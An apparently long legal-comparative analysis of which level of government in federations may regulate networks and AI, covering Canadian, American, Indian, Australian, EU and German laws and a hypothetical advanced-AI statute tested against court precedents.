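Courts have generally assigned communication networks to the national legislature. Even the German judges, who ruled against Adenauer on nearly everything else, left frequencies and transmitters to the national parliament. But the constitutions had already settled much of this. All five federations list the post as a national subject, and all except the United States also list telegraphs or telecommunications in some form, so courts mostly had to decide whether a new network fell under a subject already listed. Transport fits the pattern less well. Montreal's street railway stayed under Quebec's jurisdiction in 1912 although it connected with a national line, and *Burgess* left local flights to the Australian states.

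Regional governments have often kept control of what people do over a network. Examples include India's *Chawla* ruling on loudspeakers, the *Kellogg* ruling on children's advertising in Quebec, the *Telus* ruling on consumer contracts, Washington State's ban on online gambling, and *Junglee Games*. The main counterexamples concern broadcasting. In *Dionne*, Chief Justice Laskin refused to separate programmes from the cable that carried them, and *Brislan* let Australia's Parliament punish a woman for owning a radio set in her own room.

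Even when a regional law survives, the national legislature may still be able to legislate on the same subject. Washington's gambling ban stands because Congress has not displaced it. But in Germany and India, the national parliament cannot legislate on subjects that belong to the regions alone, which is why *Junglee Games* threatens India's national gaming Act of 2025.

### Open and closed wording

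*Brislan* and *Burgess* appear to prove that an open phrase in a list of powers covers later inventions that a closed list would not. Largely the same judges decided both cases, and Parliament won only in the one where the list had an open phrase.

In the High Court of Australia's *The King v Brislan; Ex parte Williams* (1935), three of the five majority judges did not need the open phrase "other like services", because they held that broadcasting was telephonic. The government's barrister, Mitchell, argued that the drafters had inserted the phrase "for more abundant caution".

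Judges have also extended words that had no open phrase attached. They read Canada's "Telegraphs" to include the telephone and radio, Australia's "inventions" to include a new variety of barley, and India's "entertainments" to include satellite television. Entry 31 of India's national list ends with an open phrase, but it did not help the gaming companies in 2026. The breadth of the main word seems to matter more than an open phrase. Commerce, entertainment and gambling are activities that people can carry on with new equipment, but Australia's list had no such word for travel.

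### The target of the law

Courts have upheld some laws and struck down others on the same technology, which is the strongest evidence that a law's target and drafting matter more than the technology. Henry successfully challenged the national air regulations in 1936 but lost his challenge to the redrafted version in 1939. In 1965, Australian judges upheld national safety licences for local flights but not the regulation that overrode state licensing. Canada's references on clinic licensing and genetic testing also support this conclusion.

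A legislature cannot expand its powers through the wording of its laws. Piddington, representing Dulcie Williams, suggested that services are alike if the government controls them in the same way. Latham answered that Parliament could then legislate on almost anything by copying the post office's system of control. India's judges took a similar view when they upheld the tax on phone masts. In a passage reprinted in the Supreme Court of India's *State of Tamil Nadu v Junglee Games India Pvt. Ltd* (2026), they called it "a contradiction in terms" to test a statute's validity by its own definitions.

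Once Canadian judges class a whole service as a national undertaking, a province gains little by arguing that a law aimed at that service has a local purpose. *Dionne* and the ruling on Châteauguay's antenna site are examples.

The idea is also hard to apply before a court has ruled. In the genetic testing reference, the judges all read the same short Act and split three ways over its purpose. A lawyer trying to predict how a court will describe a law that nobody has yet challenged, such as one on AI, is likely to face similar uncertainty.

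### The two gambling laws

The Quebec and Tamil Nadu rulings dealt with laws that bound different parties, internet providers in Quebec and players and gaming companies in Tamil Nadu. The Quebec judges relied on precedents about communication networks, while the Indian judges spent about fifty pages on old rulings about newspaper competitions and horse racing.

The laws' different targets may not explain the whole difference in outcome, because the two constitutions treat gambling differently. India's drafters deliberately gave "Betting and gambling" to the states. In Canada, gambling is largely a matter of national criminal law, under which Parliament lets the provinces run lotteries. Dickinson Wright lists *Johnson* among the Quebec trial judge's precedents. In that 1954 case, Canada's Supreme Court refused to let Alberta confiscate slot machines under a provincial Act. Quebec might therefore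 have lost even if it had punished players and casinos, as Tamil Nadu did.

Nobody in India has tried using a state betting law to make an internet provider block a site. Tamil Nadu's offence applies to anyone who "facilitates" an online bet, which is broad enough to cover a provider. If the state used it this way, the Indian judges would probably have to rule on the argument they left open in *Junglee Games*, that such laws really regulate communication.

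The two cases are good evidence that a law aimed at carriers is riskier for a region than a law aimed at gamblers, though only weak evidence of how much riskier.

### Other explanations

The wording of the lists explains the gambling cases fairly well but does not explain the television cases. The Australian and German lists both give the national parliament power over the post and telecommunications, and both constitutions leave unlisted subjects to the regions. Yet Australia's Parliament gained power over programmes and station ownership, while Germany's did not. Germany's constitution had an article that grouped broadcasting with the press and film, and the German judges remembered national officials controlling the news before 1933.

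Similar powers can also rank differently from one country to another. According to SCC Online, an Indian legal publisher, Parliament's gaming Act of 2025 relies on Entry 52, which covers industries that Parliament declares it should control in the public interest. Canada's Parliament used a similar power to declare reactors national. In *Ontario Hydro*, Justice La Forest held that such a declaration prevailed over a specific provincial power over electricity. India's nine-judge ruling on industrial alcohol in 2024 instead protected a specific state entry from Parliament's general control of industry. If the courts treat gambling as they treated alcohol, a declaration will not be enough to uphold the 2025 Act.

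The residuary rule best explains the aircraft cases. Canada and Australia were bound by the same convention on flying, but Canadian judges could assign to Parliament whatever the treaty and the listed powers didn't cover, while Australian judges had to leave it to the states. The rule poorly explains the gambling cases in India, where the residuary power is national but the states have their own entry for gambling.

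Treaties mattered greatly in both countries' aircraft cases in the 1930s. In Canada they explain little after the *Labour Conventions* case, yet Parliament kept its power to regulate both aircraft and radio.

Interference between signals was the best practical reason for national control of radio, and American, Canadian and German judges all accepted it. But it justifies little beyond control of frequencies, which is roughly the limit the German judges set. In *Brislan*, the Australian government argued that a badly managed receiver could disturb other sets, but it had offered no evidence at trial, and Latham declined to rule on the point. Interference also does not explain why Canada's Supreme Court gave Parliament authority over cable, since a signal inside a wire need not disturb anyone else's reception.

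Who sued and who argued the cases may also have influenced the results. No state opposed national control of broadcasting in *Brislan*, and Dixon wrote that if most of his colleagues had shared his view of the Constitution, he would have preferred to acquit Williams on the wording of the 1905 Act and leave the constitutional question undecided. New South Wales was represented in *Burgess*, which the national government lost.

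Canadian cases suggest that a government's opposition does not decide the outcome. The provinces lost the radio dispute in London, and the national government lost when it argued against the genetic testing Act in 2020.

### Recurring problems, different answers

Scholars of law and technology mostly claim that the problems recur, rather than the answers. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, sorts the problems into four kinds. A new technology may need a rule of its own, leave people unsure how an old rule applies, make an old rule cover too much or too little, or make an old rule obsolete. Disputes about heads of power mostly concern how an old rule applies. Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, also identify uncertainty about which institution should decide, and every case in the table raised that uncertainty.

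Scholars disagree about whether anything more general is worth looking for. In *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, Bennett Moses (2007) starts from examples as different as organ transplants and computer hacking, and finds their common ground in the change rather than in the technology. That fits these cases, since telegraphs and embryo technology have little in common except that both arrived after the constitutional list of powers was written.

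The legal scholar Jack Balkin writes on his blog, Balkinization (2013), that legal categories often reflect a balance between competing interests. When a technology upsets that balance, somebody has to choose which values to protect. In *Dionne*, for example, a local wire carrying distant broadcasts could count as a local line or as part of a national service, so the judges had to choose between uniform control and local control. Laskin and Pigeon each presented their choice as a reading of precedent.

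*Legal Evolution in Response to Technological Change*, a handbook chapter, warns judges not to let the marvels of a new technology distort their analysis, and notes that many of the disputes it will cause are unforeseeable. The warning fairly applies to Lord Sankey's remark that flying affected the "body politic". Chief Justice Anglin's suggestion in 1931 that radio might one day become a local matter shows how hard such disputes are to foresee. Cable later did confine programmes to a local wire, but the Court kept them under Parliament.

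### Why the table gives no success rate

The rulings are in the table because they are instructive and cover different technologies, so nine wins out of thirteen does not mean that a national legislature has a 70 per cent chance of winning the next case. If *Chawla*, *Kellogg*, *Telus* and Washington's ruling on online gambling replaced the four Canadian rulings on telephones, radio, cable and the internet, the regions would lead by eight to five.

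Even a complete list of rulings would leave out the technologies nobody went to court over. As Davis wrote in *The Law of Radio Communication* (1927), "Courts deal with controversies which have actually arisen." Regional governments hardly contested encryption, and for years nobody challenged Australia's radio regulations in the High Court. Parties also tend to drop or settle hopeless cases, so a disproportionate share of the disputes that reach judgment are close.

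Top courts then choose which appeals to hear. Canada's Supreme Court rejects about 89 per cent of the roughly 500 requests to appeal it receives each year, according to Carmel (2021) in *Government of Québec appeals Québec Appeal Court decision on site blocking*. The Supreme Court rejected Quebec's request, so the leading Canadian ruling on internet providers comes from a provincial appeal court.

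The scoring is also rough. *Burgess* counts as a regional win even though it confirmed the treaty power that the national government later used to regain most of what it had lost.

Finally, the rulings are not independent of one another, because judges follow earlier judges. *Gameskraft*, an Indian ruling on the tax on online games, came out the day after *Junglee Games*, with one judge in common, and the Supreme Court Observer's *From Skill to Stakes* notes that the ruling begins by acknowledging the earlier decision. Judges also draw on foreign rulings. In *Brislan*, Latham reasoned that if Canada's "telegraphs" included broadcasting, Australia's longer list of services must include it too. Within Canada, the judges who decided the radio reference drew on *Toronto v Bell*, Laskin built on the radio reference in *Dionne*, and Quebec's appeal court extended this line of cases to the internet.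 The table's rows for these four Canadian cases are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

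## The powers that AI laws rest on today

Legislatures have mostly regulated AI with powers they already used for trade, crime, privacy, communications or exports. Canada's national government tried to base a general AI statute on two of these powers. The bill failed, but it left an unusually clear record because it stated its purposes in constitutional terms and lawyers argued about them while it was pending.

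### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The government introduced the Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also rewrote national privacy law. Anyone responsible for a "high-impact" AI system would have had to assess the risk of harm and biased results, reduce it, keep records and notify the industry minister if material harm was likely. The minister would have been able to order a company to stop using a system. The bill left the definition of "high-impact", and much else, to later regulations.

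Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, traces the wording of the bill's purpose clause to the government's wish to stay within its powers. The first purpose was to regulate "international and interprovincial trade and commerce in artificial intelligence systems", which matches section 91(2) of the 1867 Act. The second was to prohibit conduct that might seriously harm people, which points to the criminal law power. Scassa calls the trade power the "backbone" of the bill and thinks the second purpose added little, because the offences punished people for neglecting duties attached to a "regulated activity", which had to take place in the course of international or interprovincial trade.

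That power is narrower than the words "The Regulation of Trade and Commerce" suggest, because courts have always read it alongside the provinces' power over property and civil rights. Daly explains in *Regulatory Authority in Canada* that it has two parts. One covers trade between provinces and with other countries, and reaches local sales only where controlling them is integral to controlling the wider trade. In 1980, in a case about apples on sale within one province, the Supreme Court struck down national grades for farm produce by five votes to four.

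The other part is a "general" power over trade affecting the whole country. In a 1989 ruling that upheld national competition law, the Court listed five signs that a statute falls under this power. The statute sets up a general scheme, an agency oversees the scheme, and the statute concerns trade as a whole, not one industry. The provinces could not constitutionally pass such a law, even together, and the scheme would be at risk if one province stayed out. In 2011 the Court refused to let Parliament use this power for a national securities Act, because the Act covered the day-to-day regulation of brokers and contracts, which the provinces had long supervised.

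The AI bill used the first part of the trade power. Scassa infers that it would have covered any business with customers outside its own province, which includes nearly everyone who sells AI software. But the duties began at the design stage, inside one company and perhaps long before any sale. After the apples case, a court might well have asked whether controlling that early work was an integral part of controlling the trade. The government could fairly have answered that a buyer in another province cannot see how a developer designed the system.

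Researchers at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute criticised both foundations. Macnab (2023), in *Anchoring AI legislation in criminal law puts it in a ‘precarious position’*, quotes Isaac Gazendam, a lawyer there, who doubted that criminal law could support so much administrative discretion. The 2010 ruling on fertility clinics lends some support to his doubt. Gazendam's colleague Alex Macfarlane objected that under the trade power every later regulation would need a rational link to trade across borders. They suggested relying on the general trade power or the national concern doctrine instead.

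One argument for using the general trade power is that every industry uses AI, so a law on AI concerns trade as a whole more plausibly than a law on securities did. But the bill dealt mainly with injury and discrimination, which are not trade subjects. Its overseer was also a minister responsible for promoting the AI industry, whereas courts applying the 1989 test look for a regulatory agency.

Benoît Pelletier, a law professor and former Quebec minister, argued in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that AI fails the national concern test because it lacks the required "singleness, distinctiveness and indivisibility" and is a collection of national and provincial matters rather than a new one. He would have treated AI as a double-aspect subject, which both levels of government could regulate. He also thought the bill was valid as drafted, partly because it was "very timid" and left the provinces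 plenty of room. His view and Gazendam's criticism could both be right, since a law can stay within Parliament's powers by leaving most of its content to regulations that somebody may challenge later.

No court ever had to decide. Parliament was still considering the bill when the government ended the session in January 2025, which killed it.

### What Canada has proposed since

The national AI strategy of June 2026 gives no sign of a successor to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Geist (2026) reports in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that AI minister Evan Solomon thought the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation. Lawyers quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* expect the government to put AI rules into other statutes, as two bills already do in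 part.

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, had its first reading on 10 June 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* explains that it covers AI chatbots as well as social networks because chatbots can reinforce harmful behaviour. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) describes the bill's main mechanism as a duty of care. Large services would have to write a plan for protecting children and get it approved by a new Digital Safety Commission. Social networks would have to bar users under 16 until they have that approval. The House of Commons committee on the bill had one day of testimony left in early December and will turn to amendments in the new year.

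MediaPolicy.ca notes that the government answers critics of the bill's definition of hate by saying that the bill is not criminal legislation and sends nobody to jail. That does not settle whether the bill is criminal law in the constitutional sense. The Supreme Court has accepted national rules on toxic substances as criminal law in that sense, even though administrators did much of the work. Still, a commission that approves safety plans looks more like the clinic licensing rules the Court struck down in 2010 than like the ban on forced genetic testing, which it upheld.

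The power over interprovincial communications may suit social networks better, because they carry messages between users in different provinces. It fits chatbots less well. A user's words cross a border to reach the company's computers, but software answers them, and no Canadian court has decided whether that service is a communications undertaking. The bill would exempt companies that supply only basic internet access, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*, so it would not test the line between carriers and the services that use them. Some remedies proposed to the committee are also outside national power. A paediatrician asked for media education and more mental health care, which are provincial responsibilities.

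The second bill, C-36, would replace the privacy part of a national statute of 2000 with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. According to CIPPIC, an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa, the new Act applies to personal information that organisations handle in commercial activities, and to employees of nationally regulated businesses. Department of Justice Canada lawyers describe it as continuing to "support and promote digital commerce". Both the commercial limit and the commercial language come from the 2000 Act's reliance on the general trade power. Quebec announced a court challenge to the 2000 Act in 2003 but dropped it, and a 2010 Federal Court case did not settle whether the trade power supports the Act. The closest support for its validity is a 2020 ruling in which the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the national anti-spam law under the same power.

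Other Canadian AI rules depend on who is using the system. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) lists an Ontario law that can require employers to disclose in job advertisements that they use AI to screen applicants, and a Quebec privacy law on decisions made entirely by machine. Both fall easily under the provinces' power over property and civil rights. From May 2027 a national guideline will cover the AI models of banks and other financial institutions under national supervision, and banking is one of the subjects the constitution assigns to the national government.

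### Clearview AI and provincial privacy law

Clearview AI, an American company, copies faces from public websites and sells police forces a tool for searching them. In 2021 British Columbia's privacy commissioner banned it from offering the service there. He also ordered it to make its best efforts to stop collecting residents' faces without consent and to delete those it held. Clearview, which had stopped marketing in the province in July 2020, argued that provincial law could not bind a company that no longer did business there.

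In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), the Court of Appeal for British Columbia unanimously rejected Clearview's argument that its contact with the province was incidental because its software did not take location into account. Both sides accepted that a province may regulate an outside company only if the two have a "real and substantial connection". Justice Iyer reasoned that the contact was not incidental because the business needed faces from everywhere, its database had grown from three billion images to thirty billion, and the company said it could not leave the province out. Clearview had nevertheless agreed to take steps to exclude Illinois residents after litigation there, and never explained why it could not do the same for British Columbia.

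Clearview also relied on a 2004 copyright case in which the Supreme Court treated the location of servers as one of the relevant links. Iyer gave this less weight, because a company can now keep its servers anywhere. It also did not matter that several governments might regulate the same conduct, because the Supreme Court had already accepted such overlap in a 2023 securities fraud case. Iyer left open the case of a foreign website that happens to record one visitor from the province.

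The appeal was about the territorial reach of provincial law. Clearview did not argue that facial recognition or the internet was a national subject, so the ruling is weak authority on whether a province could regulate AI systems as such. It is better evidence that general provincial laws bind AI companies, much as Quebec's consumer rules bound Telus. An Alberta judge had reached the same result on territory in 2025 but also held that part of the province's privacy law restricted free expression too much.

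### The executive order against state AI laws

In Canada, the national government's power to regulate AI was in doubt. In the United States, few lawyers doubt that Congress could regulate AI under the commerce power, but Congress has passed no general AI law. States have passed their own AI laws instead, and the President has tried to stop the states without a statute from Congress.

Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by citing only the President's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". That authority lets him direct federal officials but not cancel state laws, so the order directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. NT Lakis' *President Trump Directs DOJ to Challenge State AI Regulation* quotes the order's grounds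 for suing, which are that state laws "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce", conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful.

The first ground is the Commerce Clause's implied limit on state laws, which the Supreme Court narrowed in *Ross*. The second, conflict with federal law, is of limited use while there are few federal AI rules for a state to contradict. The order also directs the Commerce Department to review state AI laws and consider withholding some federal funds, which moves the dispute to the conditions that Congress attached to those funds.

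The order also asks for a bill to displace state AI rules, which the President cannot do alone. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the bill would leave in place state rules on child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure, and a state's own purchase and use of AI.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year halt to the enforcement of most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Members of Congress have since proposed other versions, but none had passed by early December 2026. The wording of such a halt matters because the Supreme Court held in 2018, in a case on sports betting, that Congress may regulate people and companies directly, and so displace state rules, but may not dictate what state legislatures enact. A bill that sets national duties for AI developers, or gives them a right to be free of state ones, is therefore legally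 safer than one that only tells states to stop regulating AI.

### State laws in the United States

American states hold the residuary power, so they do not have to point to a specific grant of power when they regulate AI. Anyone who challenges a state AI law has to show that it violates a legal prohibition.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. It covers those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to a November 2026 article by The Paypers, a trade news site. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. These Acts treat local and outside companies alike,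 and a developer can meet both reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. This makes the Acts harder to challenge on interstate commerce grounds.

Colorado went further in 2024 with an Act requiring developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The legislature had already postponed the Act when the December order criticised it by name. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, mainly on free speech grounds. The Justice Department joined on xAI's side, arguing that the Act denied people equal protection. In May the legislature replaced the Act with a narrower law on automated decisions. The national government thus got much of what it wanted from Colorado without a ruling on the division of powers.

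xAI has done less well in Minnesota. A new state law lets officials fine companies whose tools let users make fake nude images of real people. A federal judge declined to suspend it while the company's lawsuit proceeds, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection as case* (2026). The refusal, on 4 September, was not the first, as Longworth (2026) notes in *Minnesota's AI nudification ban remains in effect after legal challenge from xAI*. The argument that Reuters' *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026) reports is again about speech. The company says the law restricts protected expression, and Minnesota says it has drawn the law narrowly.

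The judge ruled against xAI but had not yet decided whether the law is valid. He found that "the balance of equities weighs heavily in favor of the state", meaning that suspending the law would do far more harm than leaving it in force (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). xAI is appealing on First Amendment grounds, according to KDHL's *AI Company Fails in Challenge to Minnesota ‘Nudification’ Law* (2026). If it wins, the judgment will probably limit Congress as much as the states, since the First Amendment's protection of speech binds both.

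### Export controls on AI models

The strongest federal action on AI so far rested on the power over foreign commerce. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced Claude models. It allowed them back on 1 July. Congress had delegated this power to the executive in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a successor to the law behind the encryption controls of the 1990s.

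As with encryption, a company cannot use the division of powers as a defence. The practical objection that software firms raised about encryption also applies here. If a company cannot easily separate foreign users from American ones, an export rule also determines what it can sell at home.

An executive order of the same month invited developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order describes this access as voluntary and says no license is required, and a government needs no lawmaking power to make a request. But OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model when officials asked, and an October 2026 analysis published by Lawfare, a legal website, describes the result as licensing in practice. A company has reason to agree to such requests if it knows the Commerce Department can stop its exports. If a company sued, a court would have to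 decide whether the export statute supports a general check on new models, a check that Congress has never debated.

### India

The Indian government's AI guidelines of November 2025 advised against a separate AI statute for the time being, and officials have used the Information Technology Act 2000 instead. In February 2026 they amended the rules under that Act to require online platforms to label realistic AI-generated pictures, sound and video, and to cut the deadline for obeying a takedown order from 36 hours to three. These duties fall on companies that carry other people's material, so they fit naturally under Entry 31, on communications. A rule about how a hospital or a bank uses AI would fit less well there.

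Parliament could rely on its residuary power to pass a general AI law. States would then look for an entry of their own that the law intruded on, as Tamil Nadu and Karnataka did with gambling.

States have begun to regulate AI through labour law. In 2025 Karnataka passed an Act for gig workers, such as delivery riders who find jobs through an app. It requires companies to tell workers how automated systems affect their pay and ratings. Labour welfare and social security are on the concurrent list, so the state could pass the Act, but a conflicting national law would normally prevail. Parliament's code on social security, which also covers gig workers, came into force in November 2025.

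### Australia

Australia's government considered a general AI Act in 2024, with binding safeguards for high-risk uses. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the idea and relied on existing laws. Parliament would very likely have had power over the main developers, because since *Work Choices* it can regulate companies simply because they are companies.

The limits of these powers are clearer in laws about individuals. A 2024 Act made it a crime to send sexual pictures of an adult without consent, including pictures made with AI, but only if the sender uses a "carriage service", such as the internet or a phone network. This requirement brings the offence under section 51(v), the power at issue in *Brislan*. Making such a picture on a home computer without sending it involves no carriage service, so it is a matter for state criminal law. Several states now punish making these pictures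 as well as sending them. The corporations power could support a ban on companies selling AI tools for this purpose, but an amateur who wrote one and gave away copies by hand would be harder to reach.

The Privacy Act 1988 is drafted more cautiously. If the Act as a whole exceeds Parliament's powers, a severability section keeps it in force to the extent that particular powers support it, including those relating to privacy treaties, companies, trade and communications. The Act could therefore survive a ruling that one of these powers does not support it. The treaty ground follows *Burgess*, but relies on an international covenant on civil rights instead of the convention on flying. From 10 December 2026, an amendment will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when computers make decisions that significantly affect people.

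States keep some control over AI by regulating workplaces. A 2025 New South Wales bill made employers responsible for risks to workers from digital systems, including AI, that allocate or monitor work.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of these laws and the most explicit about its legal basis. It rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Union harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. According to the preamble, member states were starting to write their own AI rules, so a company would have faced different requirements in each country. A single set of rules lets it sell the same system throughout the Union. A second basis, Article 16 on data protection, supports the limits on police use of facial recognition and a few related practices.

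Much of the Act uses a market power to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Court of Justice has allowed such uses within limits. In 2000 it annulled a near-total ban on tobacco advertising because Article 114's predecessor was not a general power to regulate the market, and a law under it had to remove real obstacles to trade or real distortions of competition. But a law that does this may also pursue public health, and in 2004 the Court upheld a ban on selling oral tobacco. The AI Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring that leads to unfair treatment, and those bans depend on the 2004 ruling. A challenger would argue that a ban does not open a market. Defenders would reply that it prevents differing national bans and lets other AI systems circulate freely.

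The Act does not apply to AI systems that people develop or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its drafters cited Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state alone. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, which the Court refused to treat as decisive in *Werner*. It covers private companies as well as state agencies, which is generous to governments, since the Court held in 2020 that EU privacy law still binds telecoms companies when a state orders them to keep data for national security reasons. If a company sells a surveillance system to an intelligence service and later to a city police force, the Act applies to the second use.

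### Who enforces the Act in Germany

EU law usually lets each member state choose its enforcement bodies, so the AI Act reopened the old German dispute over which powers belong to the *Länder*. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities supervise most other systems. The bill that Germany's cabinet approved in February 2026 gave the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the national agency that regulates telecommunications and energy networks.

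The *Länder* normally carry out national laws themselves. However, the Basic Law lets the national parliament give a task to a national authority if parliament has power to legislate on the subject, and for AI it can cite its power over economic matters. Companies sell many AI systems throughout the country, and if each of the sixteen *Länder* had its own inspectorate, each would need its own team of scarce specialists.

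That reasoning is weaker for AI that a *Land* uses in its own police force or schools, because a national agency would be inspecting another government's officials. Germany's data protection authorities, most of which belong to the *Länder*, asked in 2024 for a leading role in supervising AI. The *Länder*'s media regulators have also asked to supervise AI in the media. They point out that media supervision must stay at a distance from the state, while the Bundesnetzagentur answers in part to national ministers. A rule requiring broadcasters to label AI-generated news clips could count as a product safety rule or a programme rule, and under the 1961 television judgment only programme rules belong to the *Länder*.

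## Testing a law on advanced AI against the precedents

*SCITUS* (2026), a framework for managing AI risks in Canada, notes that no Canadian court has ruled on whether Parliament or the provinces may regulate AI. It therefore recommends that companies follow every rule that might apply to them, which it calls "prudent compliance". Legislatures cannot avoid the question this way, because they have to know which laws they may pass. One way to find out is to test a hypothetical statute using the three steps that judges follow.

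Suppose a national parliament passes an Advanced AI Act with four parts:

- A training licence. Nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of computing unless a national regulator has approved the developer's safety tests and security.
- A reporting duty. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in any of its models, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, must tell the regulator within days.
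- A hiring ban. No employer may reject a job applicant by software alone.
- Blocking orders. The regulator may order internet providers to cut off access to models that developers trained without a licence.

Judges begin with a law's main purpose and effect. The training licence, the reporting duty and the blocking orders all serve to prevent disasters. The hiring ban protects job applicants from unfair treatment, and it would apply to a cheap program for sorting CVs as much as to an advanced model. Putting the ban in the same Act would do little to support its validity. Judges would probably assess the sections one at a time, as Justice Cromwell did with the disputed sections in Canada's 2010 reference on fertility clinics.

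The second step is to find a head of power for each part. The table gives the most likely one and an estimate of the chance that the country's highest court would accept it for most of the people and companies the part covers. The estimates are judgments, and any of them could easily be off by fifteen points. They ignore challenges based on free speech or other rights, and the figures for blocking orders assume that the court upholds the licence itself.

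| Part | Canada | Australia | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training licence | National concern, 60% | Corporations, 95% | Residuary power or industries, 90% |
| Reporting duty | Criminal law or national concern, 70% | Corporations, 95% | Residuary power or industries, 90% |
| Hiring ban | Criminal law, 25% | Corporations, 90% | Employment and labour welfare, 95% |
| Blocking orders | Interprovincial undertakings, 90% | Communications, 95% | Communications, 95% |

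### Canada

An old precedent makes it hard to base the training licence on the trade power, although that power looks like the obvious basis and Canada's failed AI bill relied on it. In 1916 the Privy Council struck down a national Act that required insurance companies to hold a licence. Daly quotes its reason, which was that the trade power does not extend to licensing "a particular trade in which Canadians would otherwise be free to engage". The Act would have stopped a company formed under provincial law from selling insurance in its own province, and a training licence would likewise stop such a company from training models there. According to openparliament.ca, a witness made a similar point about the AI bill to the House of Commons industry committee, saying that Parliament has "very little jurisdiction" over a computer science researcher at the University of Toronto.

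The Supreme Court of Canada has loosened the 1916 rule a little. In 1971 it upheld a ban on selling imported oil west of Ottawa, even though the ban covered sales within one province, because controlling those sales was an integral part of controlling imports. But that oil had already crossed a border, which a model still in training has not done.

National concern is a better basis, and the closest precedent is the 2021 reference on greenhouse gas pricing. If nine provinces required a licence and the tenth did not, a developer could train a dangerous model in the tenth, and anyone could then copy it to the other nine. The effect on provincial power would also be modest, since few companies train at that scale and the provinces would still regulate how hospitals, schools and employers use the models.

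An opponent could argue that a gap in one province would add little to the danger because most of the largest models come from abroad. Chief Justice Wagner rejected a similar argument about emissions, which also come mostly from elsewhere, because it would excuse every individual source in the world. The more serious objection is that AI lacks the distinctness the test requires.

The nearest precedent for the reporting duty is the gun registry, which the Court upheld as criminal law in 2000. An opponent would cite the 2010 fertility reference, in which the Court struck down most of the system for collecting patients' information. But that system recorded ordinary medical treatment, whereas the reporting duty applies only when a developer has found something dangerous.

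The hiring ban resembles the ban on forced genetic testing, which the Court upheld in 2020. Both forbid a practice that employers might use against people, and neither needs a licensing agency. But two of the five judges in the majority relied on health, and automated hiring decisions pose no comparable threat to health. Employment is otherwise a provincial subject, and Parliament's laws on wages and working hours were struck down for that reason in 1937. Parliament could impose the ban on banks, airlines and telephone companies, whose employment practices it already regulates, but those companies employ only a small minority of Canadian workers.

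The ruling on Quebec's gambling law almost settles the question of the blocking orders in Parliament's favour, because the judges held that only Parliament may tell internet providers which signals to carry. The best counter-argument is that the orders are really about AI and use the providers only as a convenient place to enforce the licence. That argument would be strong if the Court had already struck down the licence, since "unlicensed" would no longer mean anything. Parliament would then have to rewrite the orders to identify dangerous models directly.

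### One subject or many

Benoît Pelletier, a former Quebec minister, thought AI failed the national concern test. He wrote in Policy Options that asking who has jurisdiction over AI amounts to asking who is responsible for "managing modernity". He argued that AI grew out of earlier technology, and that automatically giving Parliament power over every technical advance would be contrary to the spirit of the constitution. He also doubted that the national government could show that the provinces were unable to act.

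Other scholars have made the same observation without drawing his conclusion. Scassa writes that AI "cuts across all sectors of the economy", and notes that Canadian regulators of health products, securities and vehicles were already working on it in their own fields. *Government with Algorithms* (2025), a Forum of Federations paper on India, says that AI can be an app, a programming interface or a piece of automation hardware. It warns that treating different systems alike could mislead policymakers, and recommends looking at what each system is for.

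The researchers at the Schwartz Reisman Institute who criticised the AI bill's foundations wanted Parliament to treat AI as a national subject. Macnab quotes Isaac Gazendam on the technology's "speed, scale, and complexity", and reports Alex Macfarlane's view that something so pervasive and fast-growing concerns the "nation as a whole". These are reasons to think AI is important, but under Wagner's test importance only gets a subject past the first step. Gazendam argued for the general trade power by saying "It's about everything", and a subject that broad will have trouble qualifying as distinct.

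It is easier to argue that the most capable models alone should be treated as a single subject. In 2026 a witness urged a House of Commons committee to recognise superintelligence, meaning AI that could overpower companies and the country's security services, as a threat to national and global security. According to the transcript from Government of Canada Publications, the witness wanted Canada to prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil and to negotiate an international ban. The witness was arguing about policy, not heads of power, but this is the kind of matter that suits the national concern test because it involves one activity, a danger that crosses borders, and a need to deal with foreign governments.

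The two camps are partly discussing different things. Pelletier and Scassa were writing in 2023 about a bill that covered "high-impact" systems of every sort, and software that sorts hospital patients has little in common with software that scores loan applicants. Training the largest models, by contrast, is a single activity that a handful of companies carry out in data centres a regulator can find. In that respect it is closer to nuclear energy than to computing in general.

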